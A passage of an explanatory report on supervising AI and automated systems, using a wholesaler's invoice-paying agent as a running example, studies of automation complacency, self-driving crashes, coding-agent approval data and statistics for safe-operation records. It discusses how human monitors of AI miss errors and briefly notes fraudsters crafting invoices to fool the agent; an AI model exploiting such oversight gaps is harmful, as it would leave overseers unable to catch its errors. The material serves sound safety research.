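Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict. A firm can make a similar trade when it writes its rules. Suppose the clerks now check only a sample of payments, and 60 bills a month offer an early-payment discount. The agent has trouble only with the 15 where the discount is a percentage, appears on the second page and excludes delivery. A rule to check every bill with a discount is easier to follow than one that lists all three conditions, but it adds 45 checks a month, which cost £45 at the earlier figure of £1 each. If an error costs £20, the simple rule saves money overall when it prevents at least three errors a month that clerks would have missed under the complicated one.

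The firm can shorten the sheet further by putting some limits into software. If the bank's system blocks the agent's payments above £500, no clerk has to remember that rule. Clerks can then concentrate on cases the software cannot recognise, such as a discount with unusual wording.

Evidence on this subject is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with a system.

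### Limits that people forget and limits that move

In both cruise-control studies, drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. This is a problem because rare failures can also be the most harmful. The thesis recommends reminding users periodically and suggests doing so through the displays already in modern cars. Neither study followed drivers for more than two months, so they don't show how often people would need reminders over a year or two.

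People learn to ignore frequent reminders, just as they do false alarms. If the agent displays a warning about scanned bills every morning, clerks will soon click it away without reading it. Showing the warning when a scanned bill arrives would probably work better. Ordinary car owners may need even more help than the drivers in these studies, because the researchers gave those drivers a description to read. According to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many drivers have only a rudimentary understanding of the system and trust it too much.

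An update can also make users' knowledge of where a system works out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate version of an AI made people and the AI perform worse together, because it introduced errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old version. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 bills, all on scans, and the clerks catch every one because they check every scan. A new version makes only eight errors, but they are on typed bills, which the clerks no longer check, so the number of uncaught errors rises from zero to eight. The vendor should therefore report which kinds of bill the new version gets wrong that the old one got right, as well as its overall accuracy.

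Widening the agent's scope deliberately changes its limits, and people may be slow to revise what they learned at the previous stage. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gave people information for making predictions a little at a time. The conclusions people drew from the early, incomplete information still strongly influenced their final understanding. This happened only among those who put less effort, measured by time spent, into revising their ideas than into forming them. The experiment was not about AI, but staged deployment creates a similar situation. When the wholesaler allows bills in euros, announcing the change in a two-line email would make this mistake more likely. The clerks should spend about as long on the new sheet as they did on the original.

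### When the developer does not know the limits

Training can tell users where a system fails only if somebody already knows. Developers of conventional software can often work this out from the code, but *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that AI developers have to test a system to discover what it has learned. They need the test results to write what the paper calls behaviour descriptions, which tell users how the system performs on particular groups of cases.

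Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. Near the limits of what it was designed to handle, the system might revise its recommendation every time the data changed slightly. A controller with no time to work out why might learn to ignore the system, or might follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying users when the system nears its limits, or designing it to handle somewhat more than it is expected to encounter. But they acknowledge that these limits may be difficult to detect, and that how to validate an operational design domain is still an open research question.

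The wholesaler can leave a safety margin without knowing exactly where the agent starts to fail. If the agent reads four-page invoices correctly in testing but starts to make mistakes at six pages, the firm could limit it to invoices of up to three pages.

Describing where a system works is hardest for an agent built on a general-purpose language model, which can attempt far more tasks than its developer could test and may do well on one while failing at another that looks similar. Such models can also give different answers to the same input, so one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct. No vendor can write a complete envelope for a model like this, but the wholesaler only needs one that covers its own invoices. It can run each old invoice through the agent several times, record the results by type of invoice and treat any type it has not tried as outside the envelope.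 The clerks should know that the resulting sheet will still miss failures that never came up in the tests.

### Practising at the limits

Simulation lets people practice with a system's limits without waiting for them to come up in real work. Suppose the agent makes mistakes when two suppliers merge and reuse each other's invoice numbers, which affects one bill in 5,000. An office that handles 40 bills a day would see a case about every 125 working days, and if four clerks shared the checking, each would see one about every two years. A trainer can instead put a copy of such a bill into a practice queue right away.

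*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) recommends combining explanation with practice for military systems. Users would learn about a system's goals, reasoning and limits, then work with it in scenarios of varying difficulty. The paper does not test this proposal, but the cruise-control experiment supports both explanation and practice. Drivers who met problems without warning learned about them but trusted the system less, and drivers who expected problems they never met stopped watching for them. Reading the sheet first and practising afterwards should avoid both outcomes.

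Practice also has drawbacks. A trainer can only stage failures that somebody already knows about. Practice sessions also contain far more failures than ordinary work, because otherwise a clerk might have to check 5,000 invoices to find one bad one. Clerks who see a fault in every fourth practice invoice may start to hold good payments, so the trainer should tell them the real rate. This excess caution may fade, since the over-warned drivers' trust started low but grew as they used the system.

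The wholesaler can test its training by giving each clerk 20 practice invoices, five of which should be held. It should count both the bad invoices she lets through and the good ones she holds. A clerk who holds all 20 will catch every error, but she has not learned where the agent works. One who catches four of the five and holds one good invoice has learned a good deal, and the trainer can go over the bad invoice she missed. The test should include at least one type of invoice that is not on the sheet, such as a photographed invoice, to see whether she understands why the agent fails or has only memorised the sheet.

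## Does early experience on easy tasks teach the right amount of reliance?

A clerk can finish her training knowing which invoices the agent gets wrong and still stop checking them later. If she reviews 40 payments a day and the agent makes one error in 1,000, she will go 25 working days between errors on average. Each check in between takes a minute and finds nothing, and skipping one will probably do no harm. She gets no practice in catching errors and has less and less reason to look for them. Complacency is a decline in monitoring of a system that usually works, and a successful trial on easy tasks creates good conditions for it.

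### How monitoring declines

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

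After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. High reliability alone does not explain this, because for some of them the routine performed poorly throughout. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either version.

A clerk who checks payments between phone calls is much like the participants who were also flying the aircraft. The wholesaler could give her half an hour each morning to do nothing but check payments. The experiment cannot show whether that would still work after a year, since each session lasted only 30 minutes.

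In their 2010 review of the later research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because an aid raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. They report that this bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The wholesaler therefore can't assume that a more experienced bookkeeper, or a second clerk, would solve the problem.

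The length of the error-free run may matter less than whether the person has ever seen the system fail. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey asked 88 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had passed a skills test, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis. Half of them saw the aid make a mistake at the start. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

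| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The longer run made no significant difference. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but they checked about as much of the relevant information at the end as at the beginning. Two hours may be too short for checking to decline, so the experiment doesn't rule out a decline over months. It does suggest that a few harmless errors early in a trial are useful, and that the flawless first month a vendor might promise has drawbacks as well as benefits.

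### Errors that look stupid

Early errors can also teach people to rely on a system too little. Low-risk tasks are often easy for a person, so when the system fails at one, the failure looks stupid. Suppose it pays a supplier £31 because it mistook the date, 31 March, for the amount due. No clerk would make that mistake, and the clerk who finds the payment may decide that the system is useless for anything harder.

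Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this reaction in 2006 with an automated aid that helped people detect targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed help more.

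If a colleague made such a mistake, it would be reasonable to question the rest of her work, because people who can do hard things can usually do easy ones. Software often doesn't follow this pattern. The agent that confused a date with an amount might be better than any clerk at finding a missing credit note in three years of records. A clerk who ignored its search results because of that mistake would be relying on it too little, since the mistake had little to do with searching.

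Distrust does not always spread this way. In an experiment described below, an aid both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. People who had seen it miss alarms watched more closely for further misses but trusted its diagnoses as much as before. The wholesaler can encourage this distinction by explaining each early error when it happens. If the clerk learns that the agent confuses dates with amounts on one supplier's new layout, she has a reason to check that supplier's invoices but no particular reason to doubt the others.

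### Failing too rarely to keep a supervisor alert

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that a test car can become more dangerous as it improves. A human supervisor has to step in when the car's software fails. If the car starts to leave the road every few seconds, nobody should be testing it in traffic. If it fails moderately often, the supervisor expects trouble and stays alert. When failures become infrequent, her attention drifts, but enough failures still occur to cause crashes. Her inattention matters less only when the software is almost safe enough on its own.

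The harm depends on two numbers:

errors that get through = errors made × share the supervisor misses

Suppose the share of errors a clerk misses rises as the agent improves:

| Agent's errors in 1,000 payments | Share the clerk misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 90% | About 2 |

The agent in the second row makes a fifth as many errors as the one in the first, but twice as many errors get past the clerk. A gate based only on the agent's own error rate would show a large improvement, and the firm might respond by cutting the clerk's checking time.

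Koopman warns against relaxing supervision in this way. He thinks test supervisors probably need more rigorous training and oversight as the software goes from immature to moderately mature.

His curves are hypothetical, however, and the danger he describes depends on how quickly attention declines. When the agent's errors fall from 100 to 20, more will get through only if the clerk's miss rate rises from 5% to above 25%. If it rises only to 15%, three errors get through instead of five. An organisation therefore has to measure how many errors its supervisors miss, which the wholesaler can do cheaply on small bills.

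### Supervision on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to deal with failures like this.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the operator had failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

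The crash reflected Uber's choices as well as the supervisor's misconduct. Uber's rules prohibited using a phone at the wheel, but the company relied on her to stay alert through many hours in which the car usually needed no help, and it did little to check that she did. One crash cannot show how often supervisors stop watching, but it does show how little protection they provide when they have stopped.

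Ordinary drivers who use Tesla's Autopilot have a similar task. The system controls the car's speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Christianson and colleagues describe videos of drivers asleep at the wheel and of one who put a dog in the driver's seat. They also say studies show that people pay significantly less attention once Autopilot is on. They acknowledge that excessive trust is not the only cause of crashes involving Autopilot.

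The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024. The agency found a critical gap between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. It also concluded that Tesla's measures to keep drivers engaged were too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave them. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

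An investigation of crashes leaves out the drivers who were paying attention and braked in time, so these findings can't be used to estimate what proportion of drivers become complacent. But they show that an instruction to pay attention is not enough for some drivers, even when they see it every time they start the system. Motorway driving is also fairly easy for the software, so a driver may go many uneventful miles and conclude that she doesn't need to watch.

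### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of AI agents changes with experience. It draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, many of them through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each of Claude Code's actions, but they can let it proceed without asking. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

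| Claude Code users | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent approves all its own actions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are relying on the agent more without neglecting it, because their attention has moved from routine approvals to the moments when they need to intervene.

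The same figures could also come from complacency. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it, and a refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Once she stops approving actions one by one, interrupting becomes her main way to stop the agent while it works. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she steps in less often overall. The experienced group may also contain a larger share of people who like to delegate, because those who don't may have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

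Even a perfectly measured interruption rate would not show whether people rely on a system the right amount. Suppose two clerks each watch 100 batches of payments, ten of which contain an error, and each stops nine. One catches eight of the bad batches, while the other stops batches more or less at random and catches one. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but the first missed two errors and the second missed nine. To tell them apart, the firm needs to know how many errors each clerk let through.

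*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for complacency. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

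Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Knowing about the risks did not seem to lead to closer review. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

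The survey relies on self-reports, and some inattention is sensible. Developers were least likely to approve the reading of sensitive files without close review (21%) and most likely to do so for access to the internet or connected tools (36%), so their inattention was slightly selective. But a fifth of developers often approve access to their passwords and other secrets without close review, and only 20% of the sample keep logs of what their agents do or audit them, so many of the rest would struggle to find out later what they had approved.

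*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers did rather than asking them, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from people who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

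People objected often but still missed some problems. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote it and 0.15 where people and the agent shared the work. The projects may have differed in other ways, and early adopters who publish their logs may not be typical. Still, the pattern is consistent with people noticing when a program does the wrong thing but missing flaws that have no visible effect. A clerk might likewise spot a payment to the wrong company immediately but overlook a discount the agent failed to take.

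Anthropic treats the agent's own questions as another form of oversight and reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted more often than the agent asked, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Until someone explains the difference, a firm should be wary of relaxing its checks on the assumption that the agent will ask when it is unsure.

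### Rehearsing failures

If people become complacent because they never see failures, trainers can expose them to some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with the same kind of life-support simulation. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could be wrong, though the training did not eliminate complacency. This qualifies the pessimism of the 2010 review, because the right kind of training can make overreliance less common, though it may not prevent it.

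A companion experiment found that the benefit was narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), told 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and analysed the results of 23. During training, some also saw it fail to report two of ten faults. In the test, the aid worked properly nine times before it missed a fault.

| Error in the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had seen missed faults |
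|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

A single real failure seems to have taught the warned group about as much as the training had taught the others. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. They had learned to keep watching when the aid was silent, but not to doubt its advice. The groups were very small, but the earlier experiment similarly found that practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people watch more closely when the aid was silent.

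The wholesaler's trainer therefore needs to have clerks practise on each important kind of failure. A clerk who has practised on duplicate payments may be no better at noticing forged bank details for a supplier. It would also help to continue the practice after training ends, because the experiments followed people only for hours, which is too short to tell whether the effects last.

The firm could plant one false invoice a day among the real ones, with the bank set to block the payment if the clerk misses it. This gives her something to find and measures how much she misses. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, her catch rate is 60%. If she also finds six real errors in the same payments, the agent probably made about ten, and four got through. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the firm will overestimate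 the clerk's catch rate and underestimate the agent's errors.

### Monitoring attention

Another remedy is to monitor the person supervising the system. Carmakers increasingly use cameras to check that drivers are looking at the road while the automation is on. Christianson and colleagues suggest that armed forces monitor operators as well as AI systems, but accept that video will not suit every military job.

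A camera pointed at the operator only helps if somebody or something acts on what it records. Uber's test cars had such cameras, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. An alarm that sounds when the operator looks away doesn't depend on managers reviewing footage, and it would probably prevent the most obvious lapses, such as sleeping or watching a film.

People who look at information without thinking about it are harder to detect. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had first opened all the information needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken it in. Software that tracked their clicks or eye movements would have classed all five as diligent.

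A firm may do better by giving the supervisor a specific question to answer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. Careful people may be more likely to read diffs, so the survey can't establish that reading them makes people more careful. But the idea is easy to try. The clerk's screen could show the invoice total beside the payment and ask her to type in the difference, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than pressing Approve.

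### Removing the supervisor

A more radical answer is to skip the stage of shared control and give the system full responsibility within a narrow domain, as in a Level 4 car, so that no person has to supervise each action. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, chose this approach after employees testing a motorway system fell asleep or played with their phones.

The argument for limiting a system to a domain where it can run unsupervised is that nobody has to stay alert for a failure that almost never comes. Developers can no longer treat an inattentive driver as their backup, so they have to build a system that works without a human backup. The limits on the domain then replace the supervisor as the safeguard.

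The case against removing the supervisor is that even imperfect supervisors catch errors. Most of the students whose practice had included missed faults noticed the next one. Before removing the supervisor, a developer needs strong evidence that the system can manage alone, and the system must reliably recognise when it has left its domain. The developer must also reconsider supervision each time the domain expands, since a car that can drive itself in one city may need a person at the wheel in another.

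The wholesaler can work out which payments are worth having a clerk check. Suppose each check, made before the money leaves, costs £1. If the agent makes errors on 1% of small bills and each error loses £20, checking saves at most 20p a payment on average. Once the firm has learned what it needs from the trial, it should let the agent pay those bills alone and have a clerk audit a sample. On large bills, where an error costs £20,000, a clerk who misses half the agent's errors still saves an average of £10 a payment, even if the agent makes only one error in 1,000 payments.

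## How much confidence does a record of safe operation justify?

Before the wholesaler lets its agent pay bills alone, it needs to know how often the agent makes a mistake. Suppose clerks have checked 300 payments and found no mistakes. The agent may be perfect, but an agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong would have a 74% chance of producing the same record. With an error rate of one in 200, the chance would still be 22%.

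### The rule of three

If the agent's error rate is *p*, and one payment's outcome has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* payments in a row without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A common way to interpret a record with no errors is to reject any error rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. After *n* tasks without an error, the highest remaining rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 payments without an error, the limit is about 1%. An error rate of 1% would produce that record 4.9% of the time, which is just low enough to reject, but rates of 0.9% or lower remain possible.

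This limit is a 95% confidence bound, which means that an agent with an error rate above 1% would have made at least one mistake in the trial about 95% of the time or more. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 1%, but that probability also depends on what the firm knew about the agent beforehand, which the rule of three leaves out.

In the earlier example, clerks paid 0.2% of large bills wrongly. To show that the agent is at least as accurate, the firm would need 1,500 payments without an error, which would take about 38 working days at 40 a day. But an agent with half the clerks' error rate would have a 78% chance of making at least one error in that trial and being rejected. The firm could allow a few errors, but it would then need a longer trial to reach the same upper bound on the error rate. The gate it set in January, two errors in 1,000 payments, gives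 an upper bound of about 0.63%. That may be good enough for £2,000 bills from suppliers who return overpayments, but it is about three times the clerks' error rate on large bills.

These figures are also correct only if the clerks notice every error. If they catch only 60%, then 300 payments with no detected errors rule out only error rates above about 1.7%. All 300 payments were for small bills, so the firm still has to ask whether the record applies to large ones.

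### Why rare disasters are hard to rule out

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

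Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. If the same fleet injured nobody for about nine weeks, that would be enough to show that its injury rate was no worse than that. A developer can learn about less serious harm fairly quickly while still knowing almost nothing about deaths.

Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance and so would almost always fail the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the developer would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars.

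Aviation has an even stricter target. American and European rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. For design faults, Western regulators instead accept evidence that the manufacturer followed rigorous development practices.

### Asking about a limited period

A firm can ask the easier question of whether a system is likely to avoid an accident until the next review. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much a clean record helps answer it. In what they call "confidence bootstrapping", some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, the added confidence justifies more.

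Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability based on earlier evidence, called a prior, and revises it as new evidence arrives. An ordinary analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify all of those numbers. The conservative version requires only the few that an assessor can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

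Suppose the accident the wholesaler fears is a payment to a stranger's account. Its bank blocks payments to any account not on an approved list. After testing the block, the finance director thinks there is a 90% chance, the prior *P*, that the agent and the block have no fault that would let such a payment through. The agent has made 1,000 payments without such an accident, and she wants to know about the next 5,000, so *k*, future operation divided by past operation, is 5.

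If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it would cause an accident. Let *x* be the chance that a system with the fault would have got through the first 1,000 payments safely. Its chance of getting through all 6,000 is *x* to the power of 6, or *k* + 1. Given the clean record, the probability of no accident in the next 5,000 payments is therefore

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The numerator is the chance of a clean record throughout, and the denominator is the chance of a clean record so far. Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value between 0 and 1 gives the lowest result.

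| Chance that a faulty system gets through 1,000 payments (*x*) | Probability of no accident in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% |
| 0.30 | 96.8% |
| 0.69 | 94.0% |
| 0.90 | 96.3% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% |

A fault that causes frequent accidents would probably have caused one already, and a fault that very rarely causes accidents will probably not cause one in the next 5,000 payments. The worst case is a fault between these two, which causes about one accident in 2,700 payments.

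If 1,000 wholesalers were in the same position, the system would be sound at 900 of them and have this worst-case fault at 100. During the first 1,000 payments, 31 of the faulty systems would have an accident. The remaining 969 firms would have a clean record, including 69 with a faulty system. Over the next 5,000 payments, 58 of those 969 firms would have an accident and the other 911, or 94%, would not.

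### How much depends on the prior

Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior that a firm needs for a given level of confidence.

| Future operation ÷ past operation (*k*) | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If a firm wants to run the system for another period as long as its record so far, it can reach its target confidence from a much lower prior. To run it for 100 times as long, the firm needs to have been about 95% sure at the start, so the record has added almost nothing to its confidence.

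The answer is also sensitive to mistakes in the prior. With the same record for the agent, the guaranteed probability for the next 5,000 payments falls from 94% to 81% if the finance director should have said 70%, and to 65% if she should have said 50%.

Experts have badly misjudged such probabilities before. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had tested both of these expensive systems before use.

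Hardly anyone would claim a substantial chance that a complicated system such as a self-driving car has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting instead with the probability that its accident rate is below some very low figure. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that there will be none during testing. This gives a *k* of about 3, so after one car has driven for a month, the developer can run three cars the next month and nine the month after. If it then keeps the fleet at nine, its 13 car-months of experience support another 39, or 4.3 months of driving.

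If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, this shortcut holds for about the first 100 car-months, or one million kilometres, because an accident rate that low would add only about one percentage point to the risk over that distance. Beyond that, the developer needs a fuller calculation and further evidence that the accident rate is even lower. The method assumes the cars are no safer than the starting figure, so a longer clean record alone cannot show that they are.

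### A growing fleet uses up the record faster

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which a clean record supports the chosen level of confidence. With a *k* of 5, the horizon is five times the operation so far. If the number of vehicles stays the same, two months without an accident support that level of confidence for the next ten months.

The horizon is measured in amount of operation rather than calendar time, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. The wholesaler's 1,000 payments took 25 working days at one branch, and the next 5,000 would take 125. If the firm introduces the agent at five branches at once, with 40 payments a day at each, those 5,000 will take 25 working days.

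A manufacturer that adds vehicles at a steady rate faces a similar problem. Its total operation grows with the square of the time since it started. With a *k* of 5, the manufacturer reaches the end of the horizon when total operation is six times what it is now, which happens when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. After one year of safe operation, it therefore has a horizon of 1.45 years rather than five. In general,

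horizon in calendar time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began

The 7.2-year horizon does not depend on how many vehicles the factory makes each month, as long as the rate is constant. If the manufacturer doubles the rate after five years, the horizon falls to 5.8 years.

The drop is larger when a small pilot turns into mass production. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a firm with a prior of 0.92 runs five industrial vehicles for two years. Its horizon would be ten years if it kept the fleet at five, but drops to about ten months if it starts adding ten vehicles a month. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon is 15.4 months. A firm that has decided how long it needs to review the evidence can use the same calculation to choose a growth rate that keeps the horizon longer than that.

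### Conditions on the record

The calculation works only if future operation resembles past operation. Bishop and colleagues set out several conditions.

- The system must stay the same.
- People must go on using it for the same kind of work in the same kind of environment.
- The record must be a fair sample of that work. A summer of driving does not support predictions about winter, and a single test car cannot visit every region where a future fleet will operate.
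- The system must not have had an accident.

The second condition could fail even if the wholesaler changes nothing. If fraudsters discover that a program pays the wholesaler's bills, they may start sending invoices designed to fool it, and a record built on honest suppliers would then be poor evidence. The third could fail if the wholesaler runs its trial in spring but its busiest suppliers send most of their bills before Christmas.

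The last condition follows from the prior. The finance director was initially 90% confident that the system could never pay a stranger, and one such payment would show that it can. Bishop and colleagues think it reasonable to lose all confidence when a car that should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres has one in its first 100,000. But a fleet that just meets that target has a 10% chance of at least one accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. The method therefore suits the early life of a self-driving car, or simpler machines that might never have an accident, such as a driverless crane in a factory. Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended it to the period when a car has had some accidents but too few for ordinary statistics.

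### What an update does to the evidence

An update replaces the system that produced the record. Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the agent every month, and the wholesaler makes 840 payments with each. If the firm counts only the current version's record, the rule of three never puts the upper bound on the error rate below about 0.36%, however many years the agent runs without an error.

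Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) list software changes during testing as a threat to the validity of the tests, and doubt that anyone could afford to repeat a full programme of road tests before each update.

A developer can still use the old record after showing that the update did not make the system less safe. Any error from relying on that record is then on the side of caution. This is hard to show for software that learns from data, because repairing one fault can introduce others. Bishop and colleagues warn that successive repairs may simply make the failure rate go up and down.

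Later researchers have tried to use the old version's record without assuming too much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work that applies evidence from the old version to the new one when there is reason to think the new one is an improvement. Other work combines the old record with prior confidence that the system has no faults, which helps when the new version has little record of its own. Both approaches require some evidence about the change.

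The wholesaler could get some of that evidence with little effort by running its last 1,000 invoices through each new version before letting it pay anything. This would reveal new mistakes on familiar kinds of bill, but not on kinds the firm has never received. The firm should also require the vendor to announce every update, including any change to the language model behind the agent. Otherwise, the clerks may combine results from two different systems into one record.

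### What the log needs to record

Salako and Muhammad's own research concerns logs that leave out details. They consider software in a self-driving car that decides whether to allow a manoeuvre or intervene. The software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when there is danger, but either error might appear in a basic log simply as "failure".

Taking the type of failure into account makes no difference until the software fails, but it can make a large difference after one failure. In one scenario, the software fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who considers the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who treats all failures alike. With weaker prior knowledge about each type of failure, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

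The type of failure matters because a sceptic could believe that good software hardly ever misses a danger and that nearly all its rare errors are needless interventions. To her, one missed danger would be strong evidence that this software is bad. A failure logged without its type would be weaker evidence, because it could have been a needless intervention. The wholesaler's clerks should therefore note whether the agent paid a bill it should have held or held one it should have paid.

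Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens when an assessor doubts that successive outcomes are independent. In their example, the confidence she can safely claim rises as correct decisions accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the software is good, but it may also mean that conditions have stayed easy. If most of the agent's 1,000 payments went to the same three suppliers, for instance, the firm has learned less than it would have from payments to many different suppliers.

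The targets in these scenarios are illustrative, and the results apply only between significant updates or changes in conditions. The numbers are huge partly because Salako and Muhammad assumed extreme reliability. The finding about failure types is still useful to a firm with modest targets, because adding a column to the error log takes almost no effort.

### Koopman's objection

In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman argued that using accident-free test mileage to justify more testing exposes people on public roads to undue risk. He made the same objection to "probably perfect" arguments, which, like the one Bishop and colleagues make, start with the chance that a system has no dangerous fault. He also objected to the claim that releasing updates in phases makes them safe.

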